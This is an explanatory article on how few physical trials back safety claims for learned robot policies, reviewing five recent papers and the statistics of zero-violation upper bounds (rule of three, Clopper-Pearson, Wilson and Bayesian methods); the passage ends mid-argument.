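# Small hardware trial counts and the statistical weakness of real-robot safety claims

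## What is a real-robot safety claim, and what does a physical trial measure?

A real-robot safety claim is a statement that a physical robot follows a safety rule while a learned program controls it. For example, the rule may be that the arm does not touch an obstacle, or does not press on anything with more than a set force. The evidence is usually a batch of physical runs that somebody watched and scored. For robot arms and hands, the batch is often 10 to 60 runs, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing such programs. The program has often trained in a simulator for millions of steps before it runs on hardware, so the claim is also partly about whether that training prepared it to control a physical robot.

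### Learned policies

Roboticists call the learned program a policy. Many times a second, it converts camera images, any instruction, and often the robot's joint positions into motor commands. Most policies for robot arms start from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task. Training then adjusts the policy until its commands resemble the person's.

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts. A visual encoder turns camera images into numerical features, a large language model combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into commands. Developers start with an encoder and a language model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, then fine-tune the whole model on robot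 demonstrations. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Current vision-language-action models include GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2 and π0.5, and Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) ran all three on real arms in *ScaleEvals*.

Nobody can tell from the internals of such a model whether it will keep a bowl clear of a box, so someone has to run it and observe what happens.

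### Why safety training happens in simulation

A policy trained only to copy demonstrations will tend to steer round a box if the demonstrator did, but its training has no separate score for danger and doesn't mark a collision as worse than a clumsy grasp. Safety training adds such a score, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, a scoring rule rates the outcome, and training shifts the policy towards actions that scored well.

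A policy learning by trial and error has to hit the box, probably many times, to learn that hitting it is bad. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) warns that this kind of exploration on hardware can damage the robot or its surroundings, or injure people nearby. Collisions in a simulator do no physical harm, and training there can be much faster. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports training for 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. At twenty steps a second, a real robot would need nearly four months of continuous operation to take that many steps.

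Constrained training, the standard method, tracks two scores. Reward goes up when the policy makes progress on the task, and cost goes up when it breaks a rule. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected (long-run average) reward among those whose expected cost stays under a limit the designers set in advance. A common way to do this is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight while the average cost is over the limit and lowering it once the average is under.

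So the budget limits an average. If the budget is 0.1 steps of contact with the box per run, a policy can meet it by brushing the box for one step in every tenth run, or by avoiding the box for 99 runs and leaning on it for ten steps in the hundredth. A budget of zero would in principle forbid all violations, since costs cannot be negative, but the usual formulation sets the budget above zero, and training uses only an estimate of the average. Tayal and Nambi (2026), who propose a rival method in *ShieldVLA*, object that training on expected cost leaves "occasional but critical violations".

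Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a vision-language-action model in this constrained way for a simulated household robot. When the robot picked up objects, it averaged 0.372 violating steps per run, about 95% fewer than the 7.076 for a comparison method without a safety constraint. This average doesn't show how many runs contained a violation. It could come from one violating step in 37% of runs, or from eleven in each of about 3% of runs.

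The sim-to-real gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the physical world that make a policy behave differently in each. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) lists several: contact and friction are hard to model, real motors respond with a delay that nobody has measured exactly, real sensors are noisy and late, and light and texture look different through a real camera. Even small differences can use up a safety margin. If a policy has learned to clear a simulated box by two centimetres, and the real arm moves at 20 centimetres a second and reacts a tenth of a second late, the arm travels the full two centimetres during the delay.

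### One trial, from reset to score

A trial, also called a rollout or episode, is one physical run of a policy from a set starting condition to a defined end. The task might be to pick up a bowl and carry it past a cardboard box to a shelf. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built simulated scenes much like this one, with everyday objects near the target or directly in the arm's way.

Somebody has to write down the scoring rule before the first trial. "No part of the arm, gripper or bowl touches the box between the start signal and the release of the bowl" might be specific enough, but "The robot should be careful around the box" is not. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two of them called the run a failure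 and the third a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and that someone else do the scoring, since a second reader is more likely to notice what the writer left vague.

An operator then resets the scene by putting the bowl and the box back in their starting places, often by matching the live camera picture to a stored image laid over it. The match is never perfect, and *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning humanoid robots, notes that small differences in placement, lighting or hardware wear can change the difficulty considerably. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting layouts. After somebody reorganised the lab, it succeeded in 0 of 8 trials from the same four layouts.

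The operator gives the start signal, and the policy runs until it finishes, time runs out or the operator stops it. Safety and success then need to be scored separately, because an arm may knock over a box and still deliver a bowl. In one pancake-flipping test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues had the evaluator answer yes or no to whether the robot had collided with anything, as well as whether it had succeeded overall. One policy collided in 2 of 17 runs and the other two in none. But in the example report at the end of the same paper, on placing an energy bar on a tray, collisions with other items did not count as failures, so a reader could not learn about them from the success rate alone.

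A policy's task success rate can be much higher than the share of its runs that follow safety rules. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored simulated runs of existing policies against rules with numerical limits, including 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object in transport. On one set of tabletop tasks, fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each still broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its runs.

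The trial with the bowl is scored 1 if it contained a violation, meaning any breach of the written rule, and 0 if it did not. This score leaves out much of what happened. Fan and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no verdict treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500. A miss by a millimetre and a pass at arm's length both score 0. An arm that drops the bowl at the start and never gets near the box also scores 0, but not because it was cautious. One of the pancake policies had no collisions in 23 runs, but it failed the task in 19 of them and mostly never got as far as carrying the pancake to the plate.

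The recorded result of a trial can also be wrong. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), the Toyota Research Institute had a second group of people recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical runs. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.31% of cases and about individual rubric questions in 6.25%. The rubric questions were mostly about task progress, so disagreement about collisions might be higher or lower. Still, if a violation happens once in a hundred trials, a scoring error rate of around 2% would be larger than the violation rate the trials are supposed to measure.

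### Why there are so few trials

Each trial takes a few minutes, but somebody normally has to be there throughout to supervise the robot, reset the scene and score the result. Zhou and colleagues cite the evaluation of OpenVLA, an earlier vision-language-action model, which needed more than 2,500 runs and over 100 hours of human labour. Sandhu and colleagues report that their own manual testing ran at 14.8 trials an hour and took four hours of active human work per hundred trials. At that pace, a thousand trials of one policy on one robot take about 68 hours, and testing a second policy for comparison doubles the time.

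Hardware also breaks. Motors fail after collisions, and objects fall out of the robot's reach. Safety tests are more prone to these problems than most tests because they study events that break things, and the policy without safety training is the most likely to cause them. This is presumably one reason a lab might skip testing that policy on the real robot, although those trials are some of the most informative.

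Sandhu and colleagues used automation to cut the human work to five minutes per hundred runs. Each run started from whatever scene the last one left behind, and an AI model graded the videos. The grader agreed with people on 90.7% of its individual judgements. Its mistakes clustered where depth was ambiguous, where something blocked the view, or where it was unclear whether two things were touching, which is the judgement a collision count depends on. Automated stations also tend to restrict the robot with software, through exclusion zones or limits on speed and force. These restrictions are sensible, but they change what a trial measures, because an arm that the software stops short of the box scores 0 whatever the policy was about to do.

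### What a count says about a rate

Repeated trials of a robot carrying a bowl past a box estimate its violation rate, the true probability that a trial drawn from a stated set of conditions contains a violation. Nobody can observe this rate directly.

A commuter who wants to know how often the 8:15 bus is late has the same problem. Suppose the bus is late on 4 of 20 mornings. The observed rate is 20%, but another 20 mornings might easily have given 2 late buses, or 7, with no change in the service. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the observations reasonably well. At the usual 95% confidence level, the range here is about 6% to 44%. With 40 late buses in 200 mornings, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would shrink to roughly 15% to 26%.

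The 95% describes the method. If a great many commuters each kept such a record and calculated an interval in the same way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, but any one commuter's interval might not. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If the commuter took all the notes in July, when the roads are empty, the interval does not account for different traffic in November.

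Robot trials work the same way, provided that one trial does not influence the next and the conditions stay the same. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that it takes about 100 physical trials to measure a single rate to within ten percentage points either way in the worst case, which is a rate near one half. Safety claims are mostly about rates near zero, and for these the important figure is the upper bound, which is the highest violation rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, normally 95%. The upper bound stays above zero even when no trial contained a violation.

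### Four claims that papers run together

Suppose now that the safety-trained policy carries the bowl past the box 20 times and touches nothing. A paper might report that the policy "is safe on the real robot". This could mean any of the following:

1. The robot behaved safely in these 20 trials.
2. Its violation rate is below some value, for instance 5%.
3. It is safer than the baseline policy, meaning the same policy without the safety training.
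4. The caution it learned in simulation transferred to the robot.

The statement about the 20 trials describes what happened, and it is true if the trials were scored correctly. A violation rate below 5% is a prediction about trials not yet run, under conditions that have to be specified, and 20 trials without a violation are far too few to establish it.

Whether a policy is safer than the baseline is a separate question from whether it is safe. If the baseline policy hits the box in 60% of trials and the safety-trained policy in 30%, training halved the violation rate, but the robot still hits the box too often to be considered safe. Conversely, if both policies almost never hit the box, the safety-trained policy has a low violation rate but no meaningful advantage over the baseline.

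People tend to care most about the claim of transfer, which also needs the most evidence. Caution transfers if the *reduction* in violations that the training produced in simulation persists on the physical robot. Suppose that in simulation the baseline policy hits the box in 40% of runs and the safety-trained policy in 2%, and that the safety-trained policy then completes 20 hardware trials without hitting it. Those trials alone don't show that the caution transferred, because the baseline policy might also have completed 20 trials without hitting the box. The lab may have put the box a little further from the arm's path than the simulator did, or the real arm may move more slowly. Trials of the baseline policy on the same hardware are needed to tell whether the safety training made a difference.

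The *SPiDR* experiments tested two policies on real hardware and compared each with its own record in simulation. The robots were a small race car, with five trials per policy, and a four-legged Unitree Go1, with ten. One policy was trained with ordinary domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy can handle a range of conditions. It met its cost budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. The other was trained with the paper's own method, which adds a cost wherever the randomised simulators disagree about what happens next, and it stayed within budget. Because both policies had safety training, the experiments compare how well two kinds of safety training transfer to hardware, but not how much more cautious either policy was than one without such training. The results are also average costs, so a policy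 can be within budget and still commit violations. Five trials can be enough to reveal a failure as large as the race car's, but they are much weaker evidence that the policy that passed will keep passing.

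## How many physical trials do published safety results rest on?

Roboticists commonly run 10 to 20 trials for each rate they report, according to the October 2026 survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, which covers 113 papers that train or test policies for robot hands. Of the 89 papers that report an experiment on a real robot, 19 (about a fifth) don't state the number of trials. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the survey's author may have missed some counts.

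The other 70 papers count trials in different ways. Of these, 39 give the number of trials behind a single reported rate, for one task under one set of conditions. Their median is 15 trials, and the most common number is 10, which 16 papers used. Another 24 papers give only a total for the whole experiment, ranging from 12 to 750, and the survey's author could not classify the remaining seven. Totals can make an experiment look larger than one reported per condition. One paper reports 240 trials and another reports 20, yet the two experiments were about the same size, because the 240 is a sum over all conditions and the 20 is the number for each.

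About two thirds of papers from 2025 onward disclose their physical trial counts, up from three fifths of earlier papers, but the counts haven't grown.

All of this concerns task success, such as whether the hand turned the cube or lifted the cup. A collision lowers the success rate only if it makes the task fail. Safety researchers may run more or fewer trials than their colleagues, and we can't tell which from the survey. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the range of trial counts in safety work, though they are a small, non-random sample.

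### Papers that count their trials

The most detailed hardware results of the five are in *SafeDojo* (2026), from a group at Peking University. All the collisions its policy learned from happened in simulation. The team collected 1,500 simulated runs, half with collisions, for each of four groups of tasks. They used these runs to train a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera would record during a given series of arm movements. A much smaller network, trained on the same runs, estimates the probability of contact at each step. The policy then practised inside the predicted video, with a limit on predicted contact. To prepare for the real robot, the team added 50 physical demonstrations per task, none with a collision.

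In the SafeDojo hardware test, a box stood on the direct path between an object and its destination. The five tasks were moving a bowl to a plate, picking out an apple, putting bread in a toaster, stacking blocks with one arm, and stacking blocks with two. Each of seven methods got ten trials per task, for 50 trials per method and 350 in all. A trial counted as a safe success if the robot finished the task without touching the box. The SafeDojo policy finished the task in 38 of its 50 trials, 35 of them without contact, which gives the paper's headline figure of 70% safe success.

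These results put the observed violation rate between 6% and 30%, or 3 to 15 of the 50 trials. The arm hit the box in three of the successful trials, and the paper doesn't report whether it did so in the 12 trials where the policy failed the task. This range doesn't account for chance variation.

The same gap affects the comparison with the starting policy, which was trained on collision-free demonstrations without reinforcement learning. That policy finished the task only 10 times, 5 of them safely, so it touched the box in at least 5 trials and at most 45. This range overlaps with the safety-trained policy's range, so the starting policy may have hit the box less often, though that seems unlikely, because it rarely got far into the task.

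Two of the rival methods make a better comparison because they also train a policy inside a world model, but for task success alone. One finished 26 trials and touched the box in 17 of them, and the other finished 33 and touched it in 22. Even if the SafeDojo policy hit the box in every trial it failed, its total would be 15, lower than either. So in these trials it touched the box less often than policies trained similarly but without a safety constraint.

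It is harder to tell whether the caution came from simulation. The team's simulated tests used SafeLIBERO, the obstacle scenes that Hu and colleagues built. Safety training raised the safe success rate from 43% to 50% when the obstacle stood across the arm's path, as the box did on the real table, and from 39% to 53% when the obstacle was close to the target. On the real robot, the rate rose from 10% to 70%. If the robot had only carried over caution from simulation, the improvement should not have been so much larger. Something else probably contributed, perhaps the choice of tasks or the adaptation to the real robot.

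Contacts in simulation fell by less than the safe success rates might suggest. When the obstacle stood across the path, the trained policy hit it in 26% of episodes, averaged over the benchmark's tasks, compared with 29% for the starting policy. When the obstacle was near the target, the figures were 27% and 36%. These percentages rest on far more data than the hardware results. The per-task figures come in steps of two percentage points, which fits the benchmark's 50 episodes per scene, or 1,600 per method.

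The team writes that its hardware results indicate the learned signals can transfer to a physical robot, but that "the modest trial count warrants cautious interpretation". The abstract omits this caution and reports only that the method had the best average rates across the five tasks. None of the hardware rates has a confidence interval.

As and colleagues also report their trial counts, but their main safety result is an average cost, not a number of violations. The five trials on the race car and ten on the quadruped seem to be per trained policy. Because training involves chance, they trained five policies with each method. They published 75 videos of the quadruped, five for each policy, which implies fifteen policies across three methods. Ten trials of each policy would come to about 50 trials per method.

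Another result in the paper supports this reading. RAMU, an earlier method for training policies to be safe under uncertain physics, followed its commands in 12% of trials on the quadruped and fell in the rest, and ten trials cannot produce a rate of 12%. Policies trained with SPiDR, the paper's own method, completed all of their trials without a fall. With no falls, the upper bound on the fall rate is about 26% after ten trials and about 6% after fifty.

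SPiDR also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which makes its hardware trials more important than they may look. The expected cost on the real robot is provably at most the expected cost in simulation plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the simulated and the real physics. Calculating that distance requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement among its randomised simulators. At each step, it adds the variance of their predictions, times a weight, to the cost.

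If the weighted variance is at least as large as the true penalty, a policy that stays within budget in training will stay within budget on the robot. This condition can fail if, for example, all the simulators leave out the same motor delay. They may then agree closely but all be wrong, which would make the added cost small where it should be large. SPiDR was the only method to stay within budget in one test of this kind, a simulated version of the car task whose test environment included effects that the training simulator lacked. On a physical robot, though, the only direct way to check the condition is to run the policy and measure what happens.

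The hardware trials give good evidence that SPiDR keeps the average cost lower than ordinary domain randomisation does on these two robots, and the quadruped result was the same when the team repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. The paper makes a broader claim. It presents the hardware results as support for the guarantee outside simulation, and suggests that the method "can be safely used in real-world deployment". But each robot had a single task, and "deployment" normally means long use in conditions that nobody arranged in advance.

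### Papers that show a demonstration

One successful run is enough to prove that a robot can do something. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because a policy that hits an obstacle in a third of its trials will also produce plenty of footage of runs without a collision. Whether a demonstration is enough therefore depends on what the paper uses it to claim.

Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained a humanoid robot called AIREC entirely in simulation to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair. Safety depended partly on how the robot held the patient. A comparison policy, trained with a more conventional reward, carried the simulated patient upside down by the ankles in one training run and threw the patient into the air in two others. The team's own method rewards progress towards the wheelchair only while the robot's arms stay close to the body, and it produced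 much the same carry every time. In 1,000 simulated lifts with body masses from 11 to 33 kilograms, the policy moved the patient along a similar path throughout.

The physical robot lifted a medical mannequin 155 centimetres tall and weighing 15 kilograms, whose wrists and knees the team had loosely wrapped together to make the lift simpler. They tried two wheelchair positions. In both, the robot replayed movements recorded from the policy in simulation, slowed to a third of their original speed, without adjusting them to sensor readings. The trials show that these movements were physically possible, but they didn't test the policy itself, because it wasn't controlling the robot.

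Miller and colleagues do not report how many times they ran the robot, how many runs succeeded or failed, or how many times the robot's own safety system stopped it. They say that the same recording did not always lead to the same outcome and that they saw both successes and failures. The safety system frequently stopped the robot as it lowered the mannequin into the chair, because the load pushed several joints close to their limits.

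But the paper claims very little on this basis. It says this was, to the team's knowledge, the first transfer of a mannequin from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid with no human intervention, and a single success can establish that. It states that the demonstration "is not a full closed-loop hardware validation study". It also lists obstacles to using the robot with real patients, including shoulder motors too weak to hold a 50-kilogram person and the lack of any certificate that the policy won't act unsafely after a small change in its situation.

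Hu and colleagues make a larger claim for their system, AEGIS. It is a safety filter rather than a method for training a careful policy. The filter is a separate program that checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes those that would cause a collision. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, and an object detector and depth cameras locate it. The program then draws one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper. If the next command would bring the two ellipsoids together too fast, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that would not.

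In simulation, Hu and colleagues ran 1,600 episodes for each method. The filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17% to 69% when the arm could both move and rotate its gripper, and from 19% to 78% when it could only move it. Collisions still occurred in 31% and 22% of episodes. The paper proves that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. In practice, the system sometimes picked the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The theorem also covers only the gripper, and other parts of the arm sometimes hit things.

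The physical test had two tasks, each with two arrangements of obstacles. The paper refers readers to a supplementary video for the results, and its text doesn't give the number of trials or collisions. It reports only that the unfiltered policy collided with the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them in a way "consistent with the results observed in simulation". A filter that let the robot collide in three trials out of ten would also be consistent with the simulated results. A count is especially important here because most of the remaining collisions in simulation came from perception errors, and perception is likely to get worse with real cameras, real lighting and noisier depth readings.

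The physical evidence for SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues' constrained training method, is even more limited. In simulation, they tested it on 543 tasks in houses the policy had not seen during training: 200 tasks of finding an object, 171 of picking one up and 172 of doing both. On hardware, they report one task, picking up an object, with videos on the project's website. The paper doesn't give the number of physical trials or describe a physical run of the policy without safety training. The physical robot also differed from the simulated one, which drives around a house and has one arm and two cameras. The physical robot has two arms with multi-fingered hands and a single head-level camera, and a separate model turned that camera's images into estimates of object positions.

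Zhang and colleagues write that this transfer "validates that safety constraints can be learned in simulation" and carry over to the physical world. A video can show that the policy avoided an obstacle on the robot at least once, but without runs of the untrained policy, it can't show that the safety training was the reason. They are more cautious in the limitations appendix than in the main text, naming reliance on simulation for both training and evaluation as a primary limitation and calling extensive physical validation "a necessary next step".

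The *SafeDojo* team built its own versions of SafeVLA and AEGIS and tested them on hardware, giving each the same 50 trials as its own policy. The SafeVLA version finished 20 trials, 18 of them without contact, and the AEGIS version finished 9, 8 of them without contact. Neither result is a fair measure of the original system, because the versions used a different underlying policy and a team has less reason to get the best out of a rival's method than its own. Still, the low completion rate for AEGIS fits a problem that Hu and colleagues describe in their own simulations. When the filter pushes the arm away from an obstacle, the arm can end up in a position that the policy rarely saw in training, and the policy then fails to return to the task.

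### The five papers compared

The table lists the hardware evidence for each paper's own method, next to the simulated tests that came before it. "Not stated" means the paper describes physical runs but gives no count.

| Paper | Simulated tests | Physical trials | Violations seen on hardware | Interval on the hardware result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeDojo* | About 1,600 episodes | 50 (10 on each of five tasks) | 3 in successful trials; unknown in 12 failed trials | None |
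| As and colleagues, race car | Six simulated tasks, five training runs per method | 5 per policy | Average cost within budget; violations not counted | Standard error of the average cost |
| As and colleagues, quadruped | As for the race car | 10 per policy, probably about 50 in all | No falls; average cost within budget | Standard error of the average cost |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,600 episodes for each of two ways of controlling the arm | Not stated | None described; results in a video | None |
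| Zhang and colleagues | 543 tasks | Not stated | None described; results in videos | None |
| Miller and colleagues | 1,000 lifts across body masses | Not stated; two wheelchair positions | Failures and safety stops, not counted | None |

None of the five papers reports how many of its total hardware trials had at least one violation, so readers can't calculate a violation rate. *SafeDojo* comes closest and would need only one more column, for contacts in failed trials. Its team must have watched those trials to score them. As and colleagues recorded the cost of each trial, so they could presumably count those with a cost above zero.

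A team can do a lot of testing and still have few trials per condition. *SafeDojo* reports 350 hardware trials, which would take about 24 hours at the pace Sandhu and colleagues reported for manual testing, not counting repairs. The team divided them among seven methods and five tasks, which left ten for each combination. With two methods and one task, the same effort would have given 175 trials per method. That would be much better evidence about safety but a less impressive paper, because readers and reviewers like to see a new method beat many others on many tasks.

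Some robotics groups run far more trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute team ran 50 hardware trials for every combination of task, policy and condition. Zhou and colleagues' automated station completed about 850 episodes in 24 hours with only three human interventions. RoboArena, a project shared by seven institutions, has collected thousands of runs. All three projects were designed to compare how well policies perform tasks, and the automated station can record only whether each run succeeded.

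## What does a run of trials without a violation prove?

Suppose a lab does publish a full count of its violations, and its safety-trained policy carried the bowl past the box ten times without ever touching the box. The observed violation rate is 0%, but the true rate could be well above that.

### Deriving the upper bound

Let p be the violation rate and n the number of trials. One trial passes without a violation with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in the next, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n.

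A policy that hits the box in 10% of trials will therefore complete ten clean trials with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. At a violation rate of 20% the probability is 11%, and at 30% it is under 3%. The higher the rate, the luckier the lab must have been. To get a bound at 95% confidence, we find the rate at which that luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

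If a robot completes ten trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true violation rate is 25.9%. At any higher rate, ten clean trials would happen less than 5% of the time, so a lab can reject those rates, but it can't reject a rate of 20%.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound can be estimated as 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand called this the "rule of three" in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. It slightly overestimates the bound when n is small. Browne (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggested 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is within about 1% of the exact value for three or more trials.

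| Trials, all without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Surgical studies have the same problem with small numbers. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Even so, the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single series.

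The same calculation also gives the number of clean trials a lab needs to show that the violation rate is below a chosen limit. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula as N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), where c is the confidence and p is the limit, and uses it to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. At 95% confidence, a lab needs 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If one violation occurs, the lab needs 473 trials instead of 299 for the 1% limit.

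The derivation doesn't depend on how the robot works. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) derives the same expression for sampled robot movements, and it holds however complicated the controller is. But the proof requires that starting conditions be sampled at random from the whole range the claim covers. If an operator always puts the box in the same convenient spot, the bound applies only to that spot.

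### Confidence intervals when the count is zero

Papers often report a two-sided interval, which has both a lower and an upper limit. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact method, splits the permitted 5% error equally between the two ends. With no violations, its upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives 31% after ten trials. But the lower limit is zero, and no rate can fall below that, so half the permitted error goes unused. As GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains, the interval then gives 97.5% confidence. Two papers with identical data could therefore report different upper limits, 26% from a one-sided interval and 31% from a two-sided one, and label both "95%".

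The Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks use, fails when a run has no violations. It takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n). When the observed rate is zero, the square root is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If the true violation rate is 5% and many labs each run 20 trials, about 36% of the labs will see no violation and calculate an interval that excludes the true rate.

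*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that larger samples don't reliably make the Wald interval more accurate. At a true rate of 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but 79.2% of the time with 592.

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or one based on a Bayesian method. The Wilson interval uses the scatter expected at each candidate rate, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no violations. Its upper limit is then 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 28% after ten trials. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because it usually contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence level implies.

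For a safety claim, I would prioritize a guaranteed limit on the error rate. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) does the same in its proposed acceptance test for policies from outside suppliers. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method because the error rate never exceeds the stated level, whatever the true violation rate or sample size. With Wilson's method, the error rate can exceed that level. After ten trials without a violation, Wilson's one-sided 95% upper bound is 21%, yet a policy with a violation rate of 22% would complete ten trials without a violation about 8% of the time, more often than the 5% allowed.

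### Bayesian bounds

The calculation so far gives the probability of the data at each violation rate, not the probability of each rate given the data. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that, after the ten trials, there is a 95% probability that the violation rate is below 26%. To calculate that probability, an analyst needs a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the trials. Bayes' rule then scales the plausibility of each rate by the chance that it would have produced the data.

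The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible at the start. After n clean trials, the probability that the rate is below x is 1 − (1 − x)^(n+1). This is the earlier formula with one extra clean trial, so the 95% upper bounds barely change, to 23.8% after ten trials and 13.3% after twenty. If the lab accepts the prior, it can now say after ten clean trials that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 23.8%.

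A uniform prior is probably a poor choice here, because it assumes an even chance that a policy trained to avoid the box hits it more than half the time. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also describe as noninformative, puts more weight near 0% and 100%. With that prior, the ten-trial bound falls to 17%.

| Method | After 10 clean trials | After 20 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided | 26% | 14% |
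| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 31% | 17% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 28% | 16% |
| Wald | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 24% | 13% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior, one-sided | 17% | 9% |

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the disagreement can be worse than this. As a prior puts more of its weight near probabilities of 0 and 1, the bound after any number of clean trials can get arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that no prior is neutral when the count is zero, and that analysts should state what they believe.

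Winkler and colleagues' main example, borrowed from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's. With a prior centred on the old agent's record, they get 0.11%. That figure is much more useful, but most of the improvement comes from the belief that the two agents are similar. A robotics lab would naturally centre its prior on the violation rate in simulation, and would then be assuming much of the transfer from simulation to hardware that its trials were supposed to test.

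They also warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gives 5.3%. The upper bound may look cautious, but here it made the illness seem less likely. Similarly, if a baseline policy ran ten times without a violation, treating the 26% upper bound as its violation rate would exaggerate any benefit from safety training.

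Conservative Bayesian inference is for assessors who have some prior knowledge but can't justify a whole prior distribution. In the basic version, described in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the assessor makes one limited statement, such as that there is a 50% chance the violation rate is at or below an engineering goal of 1%. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

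Suppose the lab wants to know whether the violation rate is below 5%. The least favourable prior puts half of the probability at exactly 1%, the worst rate the assessor's statement allows for a good policy, and the other half just above 5%, where a faulty policy is most likely to pass the trials. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the policy are (0.99/0.95)^n to 1. Ten clean trials raise the assessor's confidence from 50% to 60%, and it takes 72 to reach 95%, compared with 59 for the ordinary bound. An assessor who started out 90% confident would need only 19 to reach 95%.

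The method can therefore require more or fewer trials than the ordinary bound, depending on a stated belief that other people can challenge. Salako and Zhao also consider assessors who doubt that the trials are independent. For some of them, a long enough run of good results will *lower* their confidence, so they shouldn't test unless they are already fairly confident.

### Why a better formula cannot help

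Without a prior, no method can get a lower bound from the same ten trials.

A policy that touches the box in 12% of trials has about an 8% chance of completing 20 trials without touching it. Its record would then be identical to that of a policy that never touches the box, so any formula must give both the same upper bound. If that bound is 10%, it will be wrong about the first policy about 8% of the time, more than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence. The same argument rules out every bound below 13.9%, the exact 95% upper bound for 20 clean trials.

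Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, a paper on learning under safety limits. (A CMDP, or constrained Markov decision process, is the mathematical model behind constrained training.) They consider any rule that takes in a series of costs between 0 and 1 and may at some point declare the average cost to be within a limit. The rule may use randomness and stop at any time, but its chance of wrongly approving an over-limit source must not exceed a fixed level.

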